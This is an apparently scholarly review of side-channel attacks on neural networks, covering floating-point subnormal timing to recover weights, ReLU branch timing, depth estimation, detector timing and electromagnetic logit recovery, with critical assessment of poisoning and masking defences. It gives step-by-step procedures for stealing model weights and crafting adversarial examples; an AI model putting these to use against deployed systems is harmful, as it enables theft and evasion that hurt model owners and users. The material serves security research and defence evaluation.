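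Adversarial training can also mask gradients if the provider does it badly. The models that Papernot and colleagues trained with ε = 0.15 are an early example. *Auto-ART* cites more recent work in which certain training settings for TRADES, a popular variant of adversarial training, caused masking and made the models look more robust than they were.

Even without masking, a model is protected mostly against the kind of change the provider trained it to resist. Athalye and colleagues noted that a model trained to resist small changes to every pixel gains only limited resistance when an attacker measures the size of a change differently. *Auto-ART* describes a benchmark that tested 16 models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. When the researchers scored each model by its worst result, accuracy was below random guessing.

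## How running time reveals weights and active neurons

Poisoning and masking both alter what a model returns, whereas a timing attack measures how long the model takes to return it. This time can reveal information about the model, even though a simple network runs the same multiplications and additions for every input. Some processors take much longer to multiply very small numbers than ordinary ones, some programs run different instructions for active and inactive neurons, and deep networks take longer than shallow ones. Power consumption can also leak weights, as *Guess My Weight* (2026) showed for a single-precision weight, but measuring it usually requires equipment attached to the machine.

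### Numbers too small for the normal format

A single-precision number has 32 bits: one for the sign, eight for an exponent and 23 for the digits. The format works like scientific notation in base two, with a number between 1 and 2 multiplied by a power of two. The smallest positive number of this kind is 2⁻¹²⁶, or about 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸. Smaller numbers, called subnormal numbers, have a special encoding and go down to about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵. Without them, the difference between two unequal numbers could round to zero, so a program could check that two numbers differ before dividing by their difference and still divide by zero.

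Subnormal numbers are rare, so many processors have no fast circuits for them and fall back on a slow built-in routine. In *On Subnormal Floating Point and Abnormal Timing* (2015), Andrysco, Kohlbrenner and colleagues report that a multiplication on an Intel Core i7 takes 4 clock cycles with normal numbers and over 200 with a subnormal one. In their demonstration, the same code took 0.204 seconds on normal numbers and 4.332 seconds on subnormal ones.

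Multiplication is also slow when both inputs are normal and only the result is subnormal. This matters for extraction because an attacker can choose an input whose product with a trained weight is subnormal, even though the weight is almost never subnormal.

The effect varies between processors. In the 2015 benchmarks, multiplication and division slowed down on every processor. Addition also slowed down, except on the Core i7 when it used its newer floating-point instructions. Kohlbrenner and Shacham (2017), in *On the effectiveness of mitigations against floating-point timing channels*, found further groups of slow and fast values that were not subnormal, and these also differed between processors.

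Andrysco and colleagues used the slowdown to read other websites' pixels in Firefox. A malicious page could display another site in a frame and apply an image filter to it, but the browser didn't let it read the frame's contents. The attack isolated one pixel, turned it fully black or white, enlarged it to 200 by 200 copies, and applied a filter that multiplied each copy by 10⁻⁴². The filter ran slower on a white pixel because the products were subnormal rather than zero.

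On 64-bit Firefox, the times for the two colours differed by about 25 milliseconds. The attack read a checkerboard of 2,304 pixels in just over two minutes, averaging at most about ten errors per run. Mozilla later moved the filters to the graphics processor, which stopped this version. *Data-Dependent Instruction Timing Channels* (Jhala, Lerner and Shacham, 2019) reports that a 2017 version worked against Firefox, Safari and Chrome until the vendors fixed the flaws. According to *Benchmarking Tools*, a web page for this line of research, none of the demonstrations work on current browsers.

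### Measuring one weight

*Reverse-Engineering Deep Neural Networks Using Floating-Point Timing Side-Channels* (Gongye, Fei and Wahl, 2020) applied the idea behind the browser attack to a neural network. The attacker again supplies a tiny number, this time as an input to the network, but the secret is a weight instead of a pixel. On an Intel i7-7700, a multiplication took 10 cycles if the result was normal and 124 if it was subnormal.

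Suppose the weight is 0.25, which is 2⁻². The attacker sends smaller and smaller inputs.

| Input | Product with the weight | Cycles |
|---|---|---|
| 2⁻¹²⁰ | 2⁻¹²², normal | 10 |
| 2⁻¹²⁴ | 2⁻¹²⁶, the smallest normal number | 10 |
| 2⁻¹²⁵ | 2⁻¹²⁷, subnormal | 124 |
| 2⁻¹²⁶ | 2⁻¹²⁸, subnormal | 124 |

The time jumps just below an input of 2⁻¹²⁴, so the size of the weight must be 2⁻¹²⁶ / 2⁻¹²⁴ = 0.25. In general, if the time jumps at input a, then

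|w| ≈ 2⁻¹²⁶ / a

The attacker can find the jump by repeatedly halving the range that contains it. Without noise, about seven measurements are enough to find the right power of two, and each further measurement adds roughly one binary digit.

This method doesn't reveal a weight's sign, because the processor handles signs separately and they don't affect the time. It also can't measure weights larger than 1, because their products become subnormal only when the input is already subnormal, and multiplications with subnormal inputs are slow anyway. This second limit matters little in practice, since Gongye and colleagues say that all the models they trained or found online had weights and biases between −0.02 and 0.02.

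A bigger restriction is that the attack needs inputs near 10⁻³⁸. Like the label-only attacks that recover weights, it doesn't work with ordinary image files, whose smallest brightness above zero is 1/255 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### From one weight to a whole layer

Gongye and colleagues assume that the attacker can time a whole layer but not a single neuron. To study one column of weights, the attacker sets every input to zero except the one those weights multiply. Multiplying by zero is fast, so any slowdown comes from multiplying that input by its weight in each neuron.

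Suppose a layer has three neurons, whose weights on this input are 0.5, −0.25 and 0.1. Let u stand for 2⁻¹²⁶.

| Input | Weights with subnormal products | Extra time for the layer |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10u | None | 0 cycles |
| Between 4u and 10u | 0.1 | 114 cycles |
| Between 2u and 4u | 0.1 and −0.25 | 228 cycles |
| Between u and 2u | All three | 342 cycles |

The steps at 10u, 4u and 2u give the sizes 0.1, 0.25 and 0.5. The attacker repeats this for every input and gets a list of sizes for each one, but doesn't yet know which sizes belong to the same neuron.

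The attacker can match them by timing additions. On the i7-7700, adding two small normal numbers also took about 114 extra cycles if they nearly cancelled and left a subnormal result. Suppose one neuron has a weight of size 0.25 on the first input, and the attacker wants to know whether its weight on the second input has size 0.5. The attacker sets the first input to 4,000u and the second to 1,999u and measures how long the layer takes to run, then flips the sign of the second input and measures again.

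If the guess is right, the two products have sizes 1,000u and 999.5u. In one run they add up to 1,999.5u, and in the other they nearly cancel, leaving 0.5u, which is subnormal and therefore slow to process. If the second weight is really 0.2, its product is 399.8u, and the results have sizes 1,399.8u and 600.2u. Both are normal, so the two runs take the same time.

Which run is slower also shows whether the weights have the same sign. If the run with two positive inputs is slower, the products cancelled, so the weights have opposite signs. The number of comparisons grows with the number of inputs times the square of the number of neurons, which is at most about two million comparisons for 784 inputs and 50 neurons.

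### Where the attack reads the model's output

After these steps, the attacker knows the weights of each neuron, except that all of a neuron's signs might be reversed. The biases are still unknown. Gongye and colleagues find both by looking at the network's output:

1. To find a neuron's true signs, choose an input that makes its weighted sum much larger than any likely bias, then change the size of that sum without changing its sign. If the network's output changes, the neuron is active and its sum is positive. If the output stays the same, the sum is negative and the ReLU is returning zero.
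2. To find the bias, change the weighted sum in small steps until the output shows that the ReLU has switched on or off. At that point the weighted sum and the bias add up to zero.

Running time alone doesn't recover the whole model in this attack, because the last two steps use the final layer's numerical outputs, in this case the logits. A label-only interface would hide most of these changes, because few of them would alter the winning class. Rounded, poisoned or saturated probabilities could also hide or distort them. Gongye and colleagues did not test the attack against such defences.

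For deeper layers, the attacker uses the recovered first layer to control the second layer's input. The attacker looks for an input to the model that makes one or two first-layer neurons output chosen values and gives all the others negative sums, so they output zero.

The paper's argument that such an input always exists is flawed. For layers with more neurons than inputs, it uses target outputs that are linearly independent of the columns of the weight matrix, so the equations have no solution. The flaw didn't affect the experiment, because none of the tested network's layers had more neurons than inputs.

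Rounding is a more serious obstacle. Single-precision numbers near 0.01 are about 10⁻⁹ apart. If a neuron adds a bias of 0.01 last, its smallest nonzero output is around 10⁻⁹, far above the 10⁻³⁸ that the timing test needs in the next layer. The paper assumes that the attacker has enough control and doesn't address this limit.

### What Gongye and colleagues recovered

The target was a handwritten-digit classifier with 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 50 neurons and ten outputs. It classified 96.04 per cent of test images correctly. The researchers measured each time difference 100 times, and the whole attack took less than an hour on their workstation.

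The copy's accuracy depended on how precisely the attack located the inputs at which the running time jumped. When it located them to within 10⁻³⁷, the recovered first-layer parameters were 83.8 per cent accurate on average, and the copy classified 91.93 per cent of images correctly. At 10⁻³⁹, the parameters were 99.8 per cent accurate, and the copy classified 96.04 per cent of images correctly, the same as the original. The paper doesn't give parameter accuracies for the later layers.

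These results depended on conditions that favoured the attacker, who knew the number of layers and neurons, could send arbitrary numbers as input, saw the final layer's outputs, and could time each layer precisely. Gongye and colleagues suggest getting the layer times from cache activity or power traces, which a remote customer cannot observe. Their analysis also assumes that the software computes one neuron at a time, without parallel processing.

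Later work has extended the method, including Vipat's (2023) master's thesis, *Enhancing and Evaluating Neural Network Extraction Through Floating Point Timing Side Channels*. *Subnormal Number Attacks on Binarized Neural Networks* applies it to networks whose weights can take only two values. The attack recovered all the weights of a single neuron, but only a fraction of the input layer's weights when the researchers scaled it up.

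In *THOR*, Dizani, Ghanbari and colleagues (2025) examined Intel's Advanced Matrix Extensions, circuits for multiplying matrices in recent server processors. They report that these circuits don't have the leak Gongye and colleagues used, but do have a different one, because multiplication takes less time when more values are zero. A program with 1,000 matrix multiplications took an average of 54,005 cycles when no values were zero, 45,953 when half were zero, and 38,747 when all were. The time can therefore reveal which weights are zero.

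### Branches in activation functions

Running time can also depend on whether a neuron is active. If a programmer writes the ReLU as an if-statement, the processor runs different instructions for positive and negative sums, and jumping to another part of the program can take extra time.

If both cases take a fixed time, the total time reveals how many neurons are active. Suppose a layer has 100 neurons, and the ReLU takes 10 cycles for an active neuron and 14 for an inactive one. With k active neurons, the activation functions take

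10k + 14(100 − k) = 1,400 − 4k cycles

A measurement of 1,240 cycles means that 40 neurons are active, but it doesn't show which ones. The time stays the same if one neuron switches on while another switches off. *Timing Black-Box Attacks* (Nakai, Suzuki and Fujino, 2021) reports a relationship of this kind on microcontrollers, the small processors inside everyday devices, and uses it to craft adversarial examples.

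An attacker can learn more by changing the input gradually. Each time a neuron switches on or off, the total running time steps up or down, and at that point w·x + b = 0 for that neuron. Jagielski and colleagues' extraction attack found the same points from breaks in the slope of the logits. In principle, timing could locate them without logits. Whether the time rises or falls would also show on which side the neuron is active, which was the hardest thing to determine in the label-only attacks.

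In *Leaky Nets*, Maji, Banerjee and Chandrakasan (2021) showed how running time leaks information about a single neuron on an ATmega328P microcontroller, where the ReLU took fewer cycles for positive sums than for negative ones. With all inputs at zero, the sum equals the bias, so the running time reveals the bias's sign. The attacker then raises one input from 0 to 255 while keeping the others at zero.

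In their example, the bias was about −50.9 and the first weight about 0.260. The sum became positive when the input reached 196, so the bias is about −196 times the weight. For a second weight, about 0.295, the sum became positive at 173. The second weight is therefore about 196/173 = 1.13 times the first, close to the true ratio of 1.14. These ratios are enough because, as in the query-based attacks, the neuron's overall scale doesn't matter.

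A weight with the same sign as the bias cannot make the sum change sign on its own. In that case, the researchers first set another input to its maximum, which pushes the sum to the other side of zero. They also timed the multiplications, whose duration on this chip depends on the digits of both numbers. They recovered all the weights and biases of a two-layer digit classifier with an error below 1 per cent.

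This attack needs only whole-number inputs from 0 to 255, and it uses timing to find the signs and biases that Gongye and colleagues had to read from the output. However, Maji and colleagues could connect equipment to the device and used its power trace to identify each multiplication and ReLU, which gave them much more detail than the total time of a query.

The same ReLU can leak on one system and not on another. Tyvodar, Rechberger and colleagues (2026), in *A Constant-Time Implementation Methodology for Activation Functions on Microcontrollers*, wrote ReLU as an ordinary conditional expression. Their compiler turned the expression into a fixed sequence of instructions without a jump, which took about 12 cycles for every input they tried.

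More complicated functions were easier to identify by timing. Standard versions of two smooth activation functions, the sigmoid and the hyperbolic tangent, took about 221 and 403 cycles, and their times varied with the input. An attacker can use such differences to identify which activation function a network contains. *CSI Neural Network* (2018) reports distinct timing patterns for the sigmoid, hyperbolic tangent, ReLU and softmax across 2,000 measurements, with ReLU the fastest.

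### Estimating the number of layers

Total running time also reveals something about a network's architecture. Each layer has to wait for the previous one, so the network's running time is the sum of its layers' times. In *Stealing Neural Networks via Timing Side Channels*, Duddu, Samanta and colleagues (2018) found that time grew roughly in proportion to depth, both in simple networks and in networks with connections that skip layers.

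Researchers timed 100 networks of different sizes and trained a statistical model to predict a network's depth from its running time. The best method, a random forest, accounted for 86 per cent of the variation in depth. Its mean squared error was 3.77, or a typical error of about two layers.

The researchers then tested two of their methods on three new networks.

| True depth | Random forest's estimate | Boosted decision trees' estimate |
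|---|---|---|
| 9 | 8.8 | 8.1 |
| 11 | 10.15 | 10.02 |
| 13 | 12.8 | 12.6 |

Duddu and colleagues count all six estimates as correct because they always round up. With ordinary rounding, the random forest would get two of the three depths right and the boosted trees only one. Three networks are too few to justify always rounding up.

A network's exact depth is hard to infer from its running time because wider layers also take longer. In a sample of the researchers' data, versions of the 16-layer network VGG16 took 0.50 to 0.86 seconds and versions of the 19-layer VGG19 took 0.55 to 1.11 seconds, so a time of 0.7 seconds could come from either.

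After estimating the target's depth, the researchers searched automatically for a good architecture with that many layers and trained candidates on the target's predictions. Poisoning those predictions could therefore still harm the copy, even if it doesn't hide the depth. The copies were 85.3 to 86.1 per cent accurate on CIFAR-10, compared with 88.0 to 90.2 per cent for the originals. The evaluation doesn't include a search without the timing information, so it doesn't show how much knowing the depth helped.

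The attacker needs the same type of processor as the target to collect suitable training data. Duddu and colleagues measured only neural networks running on their own machine, using a clock that counts only the processor time spent on the program itself. They discuss how a remote attacker might subtract network delays, but did not try it.

### How many measurements an attacker needs

Running the same computation twice rarely takes exactly the same time. Other programs interrupt it, and the data it needs may or may not already be in fast memory. An attacker comparing two inputs therefore has to time each one repeatedly and compare the averages.

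Let δ be the true time difference, s the standard deviation of the noise in one measurement, and n the number of measurements per input. The random error in the difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of s√(2/n). The true difference, measured in units of this error, is

t = δ / (s√(2/n))

which gives

n = 2t² · (s/δ)²

*A Desynchronization-Based Countermeasure Against Side-Channel Analysis of Neural Networks* (2023) counts a difference as evidence of a leak if t is above 4.5 or below −4.5. With t = 4.5, the formula becomes n ≈ 40 · (s/δ)². That study used 5,000 measurements of one fixed input and 5,000 of random inputs, enough to detect a difference about a tenth as large as the noise.

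One subnormal multiplication takes 114 extra cycles, or 38 nanoseconds on a 3-gigahertz processor. For this delay, the next table shows how many measurements of each input the attacker needs at different noise levels.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Measurements per input |
|---|---|
| 38 nanoseconds | About 40 |
| 1 microsecond | About 28,000 |
| 100 microseconds | About 280 million |
| 1 millisecond | About 28 billion |

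Ten times as much noise requires a hundred times as many measurements. At a thousand queries a second, the measurements in the last row would take more than ten months for each input, and finding one weight requires many such comparisons.

By the same rule, an attacker who doubles the timing difference needs only a quarter as many measurements, if the noise stays the same. In the browser attack, Andrysco and colleagues copied the pixel 40,000 times, which turned a difference of a few cycles into one of about 25 milliseconds, while the noise grew much less.

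Random delays can hide which activation function a model uses in any single timing, but many timings together can still reveal it. Tyvodar and colleagues added delays that gave the timings a standard deviation of about 4.5 microseconds, while the average times of their three activation functions were only 2.1 to 2.4 microseconds apart. They could no longer tell the functions apart from individual timings, but after about 2,000 measurements a statistical comparison clearly favoured the right function in each case. The formula suggests that fewer than 200 would have been enough for averages this far apart.

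The formula assumes that the noise is independent from one measurement to the next and has no trend. If a processor speeds up or slows down halfway through an attack, more averaging won't remove the error. Poor calibration caused such errors in some browser tests. In one 32-bit version of Firefox, the attack misread an average of 146 of the 1,152 black pixels because a few runs set the dividing line between black and white in the wrong place. To guard against occasional very slow runs, Gongye and colleagues averaged only the most frequent of their 100 measurements.

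## Timing attacks tested against poisoned and masked models

In theory, an attacker who only measures time should learn as much from a model with either defence as from an undefended one. Prediction poisoning alters an answer that the network has already computed, so it can't change how long the computation took. Gradient masking gives the network different weights, but a processor multiplies by a given weight at the same speed whatever training method produced it.

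Dizani and colleagues used a timing attack on Intel's matrix circuits to find every zero among 64 weights of a single-layer network. The attack doesn't read the network's output, so they conclude that poisoning the output with noisy or rounded confidence scores can't stop it. Vipat's master's thesis at Arizona State University extends the argument to gradient masking and applies a timing attack to digit classifiers trained with defensive distillation.

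The argument depends on two conditions that are not always met. The attack must need only the running time, and the defences must not change the part of it that the attack uses.

### What the attacks need besides time

Most timing attacks also use the model's output in some way. Biton, Misra and colleagues (2023) use it even in *The Adversarial Implications of Variable-Time Inference*, where they attack programs that find objects in pictures. *When Side-Channel Attacks Break the Black-Box Property of Embedded Artificial Intelligence* (Coqueret and Sentieys, 2023) describes an attack that needs no output, but it measures a chip's electromagnetic radiation instead of its running time.

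| Attack | What the attacker measures | What the attacker needs from the output | Defence in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gongye and colleagues | Running time | Whether the last layer's values change | None |
| Duddu and colleagues | Running time | Predictions on which to train a copy | None |
| Vipat | Simulated running time | Nothing, except to settle one sign per neuron | Defensive distillation |
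| Nakai and colleagues | Running time | The label, to know when to stop | Hidden probabilities |
| Biton and colleagues | Running time | Whether the program still finds the object | Hidden confidence |
| Coqueret and Sentieys | Radiation | Nothing | Hidden probabilities |

Some kinds of poisoning defeat Gongye and colleagues' attack, but probably not all do. Vipat writes that poisoning defeats the attack because it depends on the output, but the attack finds signs and biases by checking only whether the output changes, not by how much. The reverse sigmoid applies a fixed formula, so a change in the clean probabilities usually still changes the altered ones. ModelGuard-S would hide many changes, because it gives the same reply to many different clean answers. A saturated softmax would hide them too.

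### Whether the defences affect the timing

Poisoning takes time, which an attacker who times the whole query also measures. In Khaled and colleagues' comparison, the reverse sigmoid left the average query time at 0.10 milliseconds, but MAD raised it to 58 milliseconds. If the duration of each query varied randomly by 1 per cent, an attacker trying to detect one slow multiplication of 38 nanoseconds would need about 28,000 timings of each input on the undefended model and about 9 billion on the model with MAD. MAD wasn't designed to provide this protection, and the reverse sigmoid wouldn't provide it.

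Adaptive Misinformation causes a different problem for the attacker because it feeds every input to both the real model and a second network, the misinformation model. If both run on a processor that handles subnormal numbers slowly, a tiny input slows both. With 50 neurons in each first layer, the attacker would find 100 weight sizes for every input. Timing the additions would still show which weights belong to the same neuron, but not which neurons belong to the real model. None of the researchers in the table tested this.

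Masking can also make weights too large for the attack to measure. Defensive distillation at temperature 10 makes the logits roughly ten times as large. In a network with one layer and no biases, the weights have to grow by the same factor, so a weight of 0.25 becomes 2.5, and the subnormal test can only measure weights up to 1. In a deeper network the growth is spread over several layers, so weights are less likely to exceed 1. An attacker might still measure a large weight by cancelling its product against the product of a weight already known.

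Distillation might create a new timing leak. Software often computes the softmax by subtracting the largest logit from all the logits and then taking exponentials. In single precision, the exponential of any number between about −88 and −103 is subnormal. Gaps that large are rare between the logits of an ordinary network but plausible in a distilled one. The softmax then has to divide a subnormal number by the sum of the exponentials, which is slow on many processors. The running time could therefore reveal changes in the logits in the range where the returned probabilities have stopped changing.

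### Recovering weights without reading the output

Vipat's attack builds on Subneural, a program that Zachary Wimer, a doctoral student at Arizona State, wrote for an unpublished dissertation. Like Gongye and colleagues, Subneural finds the sizes of the weights by looking for the inputs at which products become subnormal. It differs in its later steps, which also rely on timing.

In Wimer's version, the program found the weights' signs by trying combinations, and each additional weight doubled the number of combinations. It could find biases only in networks whose activation function, such as the hyperbolic tangent, is itself slow on subnormal numbers, which excluded networks with ReLUs. Vipat replaced both steps with tests that time additions.

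Vipat compares the signs of two weights with the same test as Gongye and colleagues, in which two tiny products nearly cancel in one of two runs. However, Vipat sets all other inputs to 1 instead of zero. The neuron adds its products one after another. If it adds the chosen two first, one of the runs is slow, and which run is slow shows whether the weights have the same sign.

If the neuron adds one of the other products first, the tiny ones disappear in rounding and both runs are fast. A slow run therefore also shows which two inputs come first in the sum. The attacker then sets the first input to zero, looks for the input added after the second, and repeats this along the sum. For a neuron with 784 inputs, this takes at most about 1.2 million tests, compared with 2⁷⁸⁴ possible combinations of signs.

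The bias is harder to recover because it is so much larger than the tiny products that they are lost when added to it. In Vipat's attack, the attacker guesses the bias and uses one input to produce a product of the same size as the guess and opposite sign. Two more inputs produce tiny products that nearly cancel each other. If the guess is right, the first product cancels the bias, only the tiny products remain, and adding them is slow. In practice, rounding usually leaves a small remainder of the bias, so the attacker needs more inputs to cancel it.

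An attacker can't tell from the timing of additions and multiplications whether the signs of a neuron's weights and bias are all reversed. Reversing them all keeps every product and sum the same size, so the operations take exactly as long as before. To resolve this, Vipat assumes that each neuron's first weight is positive. Without this assumption, a single-layer classifier with ten neurons could be any of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 networks. A few labels would probably be enough to find the right one, and most poisoning leaves the labels correct. A hidden layer of 50 neurons has 2⁵⁰ possibilities, and the attacker would need another clue, such as a ReLU whose running time depends on the sign of the sum.

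### What Vipat measured

The targets were a single neuron, a single layer of neurons, and a support vector machine, which is an older type of classifier that also computes weighted sums. The table gives the average error in the weights recovered from the single layer and in the biases recovered from the single neuron.

| Precision | Error in weights | Error in biases |
|---|---|---|
| Single (32 bits) | 1.57 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.48 × 10⁻⁸ |
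| Double (64 bits) | 1.80 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 2.72 × 10⁻¹⁷ |

These errors are near the limit of single precision. Neighbouring numbers just below 0.25 are 1.49 × 10⁻⁸ apart in that format, so the attack typically missed by about one step in the last digit.

However, Vipat's timings came from a library that uses the operands of each calculation to predict how long it should take, not from measurements on a processor. The timings had no noise, so each input had to be tried only once. The small errors show that the method's arithmetic is sound, but they don't show whether an attacker could tell slow runs from fast ones on a working server.

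Vipat estimates that a real attack would have to repeat each input between 1,000 and 100,000 times. A single-layer digit classifier has 7,840 weights, and finding the size of one weight to full single precision takes about 30 timings. Finding the sizes of all the weights, without their signs, would therefore take between 235 million and 23.5 billion queries. At a thousand queries a second, that would take between three days and nine months.

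Biases would take longer to recover. If they lie between −0.02 and 0.02, the range that Gongye and colleagues observed, covering that range would take 1.6 million guesses per bias, even with guesses spaced as widely as the reported error. With 1,000 repeats per guess, one bias could take up to 18 days. Vipat calls this the slowest stage by several orders of magnitude and did not recover the biases of a whole layer, because the attacker would have to guess several biases at once without knowing which weights go with which.

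By comparison, the attacker in Lee and colleagues' study needed 19,200 labels to make a copy that agreed with a digit classifier on 96 per cent of images. A timing attack would produce a more exact copy but would need many thousands of times as many queries.

### Vipat's tests of the defences

Vipat argues that the attack is immune to prediction poisoning, but the thesis contains no experiment with poisoned probabilities. Such an experiment in the same simulator would have added little, because the attack doesn't use the probabilities and the simulator doesn't count the time that poisoning takes. A more informative experiment would run a real defence such as MAD on a real processor and time the complete query.

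Vipat did test masking on several digit classifiers, from single layers without biases to shallow fully connected networks, each distilled at temperature 10. For comparison, Vipat ran the query-based attack by Ilyas and colleagues, which estimates gradients from returned probabilities. Starting from a picture of a 1, the attack produced an image that the original network classified as a 7, but it found no adversarial example for the distilled network. Vipat then loaded the distilled network's weights into the simulator and reports that the timing attack recovered them.

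This picture of a 1 is the only example in the thesis. Vipat doesn't give the query-based attack's success rate, the number of queries or a limit on how much the picture could change. It is also unclear which of the distilled networks the timing attack recovered. The reported errors come from single-layer targets. Vipat says the attack is possible in theory on networks with several layers, but rounding errors accumulate with depth.

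The comparison also makes timing look more necessary than it is. Distillation flattens the probabilities that Ilyas and colleagues' method depends on, so that method was likely to fail. Label-only methods such as the Boundary Attack can fool distilled networks without access to their weights.

Vipat didn't make adversarial examples from the recovered weights either, and instead cites *Extending Defensive Distillation* for the claim that such examples transfer to distilled models. This gap matters less than the simulated timing, which leaves it doubtful that the weights could be recovered from a real machine. An exact copy has the same class boundaries as the original, so any input that fools the copy also fools the original, and Carlini and Wagner had already shown how to attack a distilled network whose weights are known.

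A third experiment concerned defences that store recent queries and raise an alarm if a new one is too close to them on average. The plain timing attack was easier to spot than a gradient-based one, because its similar queries were 0.01 apart on average, compared with 0.04. When Vipat alternated between searches for different weights, the average distance rose to 1.4. Nearly all the pixels in these queries are still set to zero, so a detector that examines the content of each query would easily spot them.

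Detection stops a timing attack only if the provider acts on it before running the network. D-ADD, for example, needs the network's internal features to assess a query, so by the time it can switch to a random answer, the network has already done much of the computation the attacker wants to time.

### Making adversarial examples from time alone

Nakai and colleagues used time to fool a network without first recovering its weights. They had noticed in simulations that switching on extra neurons in the first layer tends to lower the probability of the correct class. On their microcontroller, a ReLU took two cycles longer when its neuron was active, so a slower run meant more active neurons. The attack goes as follows:

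1. Choose a small ε, such as 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.
2. For each pixel, time the network once with the pixel raised by ε and once with it lowered by ε. Remember which change made the network slower.
3. Apply the slower change to every pixel at once and send the result.
4. If the label is still correct, increase ε by 0.05 and start again.

The attacker can't choose which wrong class the network will return, because the running time reveals only how many neurons are active. Sigmoid activation functions run faster when a neuron is active, so for networks that use them, the attacker instead keeps the change that gives the shorter running time.

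The researchers tested the attack on two real microcontrollers that returned only labels. One ran a digit classifier with three hidden layers and 97.47 per cent accuracy, and the other ran a convolutional network for CIFAR-10 with 81.96 per cent accuracy. Across 1,000 images per model, the attack changed the label at an average ε of 0.16 on digits and 0.26 on CIFAR-10. Random noise needed 0.35 and 0.44 to do the same.

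Random noise is a weak baseline because it uses no information about the network. A label-only method such as the Boundary Attack would have been a fairer comparison, but Nakai and colleagues compare their attack with such methods only by the number of queries. A digit has 784 pixels and each needs two timings, so an attack that succeeds at the third value of ε, 0.15, takes 784 × 2 × 3 = 4,704 queries. The paper cites 23,000 to 300,000 queries for label-only attacks on the same dataset.

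The figure of 4,704 allows only one timing of each change. This is surprising because two cycles last about 17 nanoseconds on the 120-megahertz chip, while the researchers' figures imply that a whole query takes about 0.2 seconds. They timed the queries with a Python program on a computer connected to the board by a serial link, and they don't explain how single measurements could detect such small differences.

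They do have good evidence that the ReLU is the source of the signal. When they rewrote it to take the same time for every input, the average ε for ten sample digits rose from 0.135 to 0.38, while random noise needed only 0.27 on the same digits. The attack also did no better than noise on two boards with accelerators, a Jetson Nano and a Coral Edge TPU. The researchers assume this is because these chips process many neurons at once.

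Nakai and colleagues tested their attack on two ordinarily trained networks with label-only access, not on a masked model. They write in their abstract that the attack evades gradient masking, but they use that term to mean hiding the output probabilities. The attack might well work on a distilled network, whose class boundaries lie about as close to the images as before, but distillation changes the weights and could change which neurons a given pixel activates.

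### Time as a substitute for hidden confidence

Biton and colleagues exploited a step that comes after the neural network in YOLOv3, an object detector that marks objects in a picture with rectangular boxes. The network usually proposes several overlapping boxes for one object and gives each a confidence score. The program discards boxes with low scores and passes the rest to an algorithm called non-maximum suppression. This algorithm keeps the box with the highest score, deletes the boxes that largely overlap it, and repeats with the remaining boxes until none are left.

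This algorithm takes longer when there are more boxes. When the detector is confident about an object, more boxes pass the first filter, so the clean-up takes longer. The attacker can't see the scores but can estimate them from the running time. For pictures with a single object, the rank correlation between the number of boxes and the running time was 0.83.

An attacker can strengthen the signal by copying the object many times in one picture. A seven-by-seven grid of copies raised the correlation to 0.90. The network's own running time depends on the picture's size, not its content, so the attacker can measure it with black pictures and subtract it. The researchers also timed the detector over a web connection through a virtual private network and found only slightly lower correlations. This makes theirs the most realistic of these measurements for a remote service. The attack uses ordinary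 pictures, with no inputs near 10⁻³⁸.

To hide an object from the detector, the attack makes 20 randomly altered versions of the picture, times the detector on each, and moves the picture towards the versions that the detector processed faster. It repeats this until the detector no longer finds the object. This closely resembles the NES method, but uses running time instead of the returned probability.

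On 280 pictures, the timing attack needed clearly smaller changes than a version that used only the detector's decisions. But that version was weak because it gave all altered pictures the same weight as long as the detector found the object in each, so at first it moved in a random direction. The experiment shows that timing contains useful information about confidence, but not that the attack beats the best label-only methods.

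Biton and colleagues tested neither poisoned scores nor a masked detector. Poisoning the scores after the clean-up wouldn't change how many boxes the algorithm had to process, so their attack should still work. Masking could obstruct it, because the attack uses running time to estimate the scores that masking flattens. If those scores were saturated near 1, a small change to the picture wouldn't push any box below the filter's threshold, so the running time wouldn't change. Masking can't affect timing attacks that recover weights.

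### Reading the logits from a chip

Coqueret and Sentieys avoid this problem by measuring the logits before the softmax turns them into probabilities. Their target was a digit classifier on a microcontroller, with a softmax function from NNOM, a free software library for small devices. The function first searches for the largest logit, so the processor has to load each logit from memory. Each load produces electromagnetic radiation that depends slightly on the logit's value.

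The attacker first needs a device identical to the target. Coqueret and Sentieys modified the software on such a device so that all logit values occurred equally often, recorded its radiation 1.9 million times, and trained a neural network to recognise the values from the recordings. On the target, this network recovered all ten logits from five recordings of the same query. Two simpler statistical methods recovered only about 66 and 80 per cent of the logits on average, from roughly twice as many recordings.

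The attacker can then use any method that estimates gradients from logits or probabilities. The researchers used one that alters pixels slightly and measures the effect. Each adversarial example took up to 10,000 rounds of five recordings, or at most 50,000 recordings. The attack works even if the device returns no label.

They compared the result with adversarial examples made on a substitute network.

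| | Recovered logits | Substitute network |
|---|---|---|
| Examples that fooled the target | 100% | 56.61% |
| Average size of the change (Euclidean length) | 7.54 | 5.80 |
| Queries | 1.9 million | 6,000 |

The 100 per cent success rate leaves out failed runs, because an attack that works directly on the target produces an adversarial example only when it has fooled the target. Coqueret and Sentieys acknowledge that 10,000 rounds were sometimes too few. The substitute's examples also changed the pictures less. However, most of the 1.9 million queries need to be made only once, because the trained recogniser should work for other classifiers that use the same library and type of chip.

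The experiment doesn't test a timing attack, and the attacker must hold a probe near the chip. It does show that returning only labels hides the logits from customers but not from someone with access to the device. A saturated softmax shouldn't hide them from that person either, although the researchers didn't test a distilled network.

### Stolen weights and robust models

A defence can fail against model theft without failing against adversarial examples, and vice versa. Masking no longer protects a distilled classifier once an attacker recovers its weights. An adversarially trained model can be stolen in the same way, but it keeps whatever robustness it has. Athalye and colleagues measured 47 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 against an attacker who already had the weights, so stealing them through timing can't be expected to lower that figure.

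Vipat accepts this distinction and concludes that, against models hardened by adversarial training, the timing attack is useful only for theft. That goes a little too far, since a model that keeps 47 per cent accuracy is still wrong on more than half of the altered images, and the weights would help an attacker find them.

A timing attack is more useful for stealing a model when poisoning protects that model well. Digit classifiers are easy to copy from labels, so poisoning does little to protect them and a thief has little need for timing. Poisoning protects better when there are many classes, as with the 200 bird species, but the networks for such tasks are deep and convolutional. Vipat writes that in convolutional networks an attacker can't tell where a slow operation took place. The timing attack least affected by poisoning therefore doesn't yet work on the models that poisoning protects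 best.

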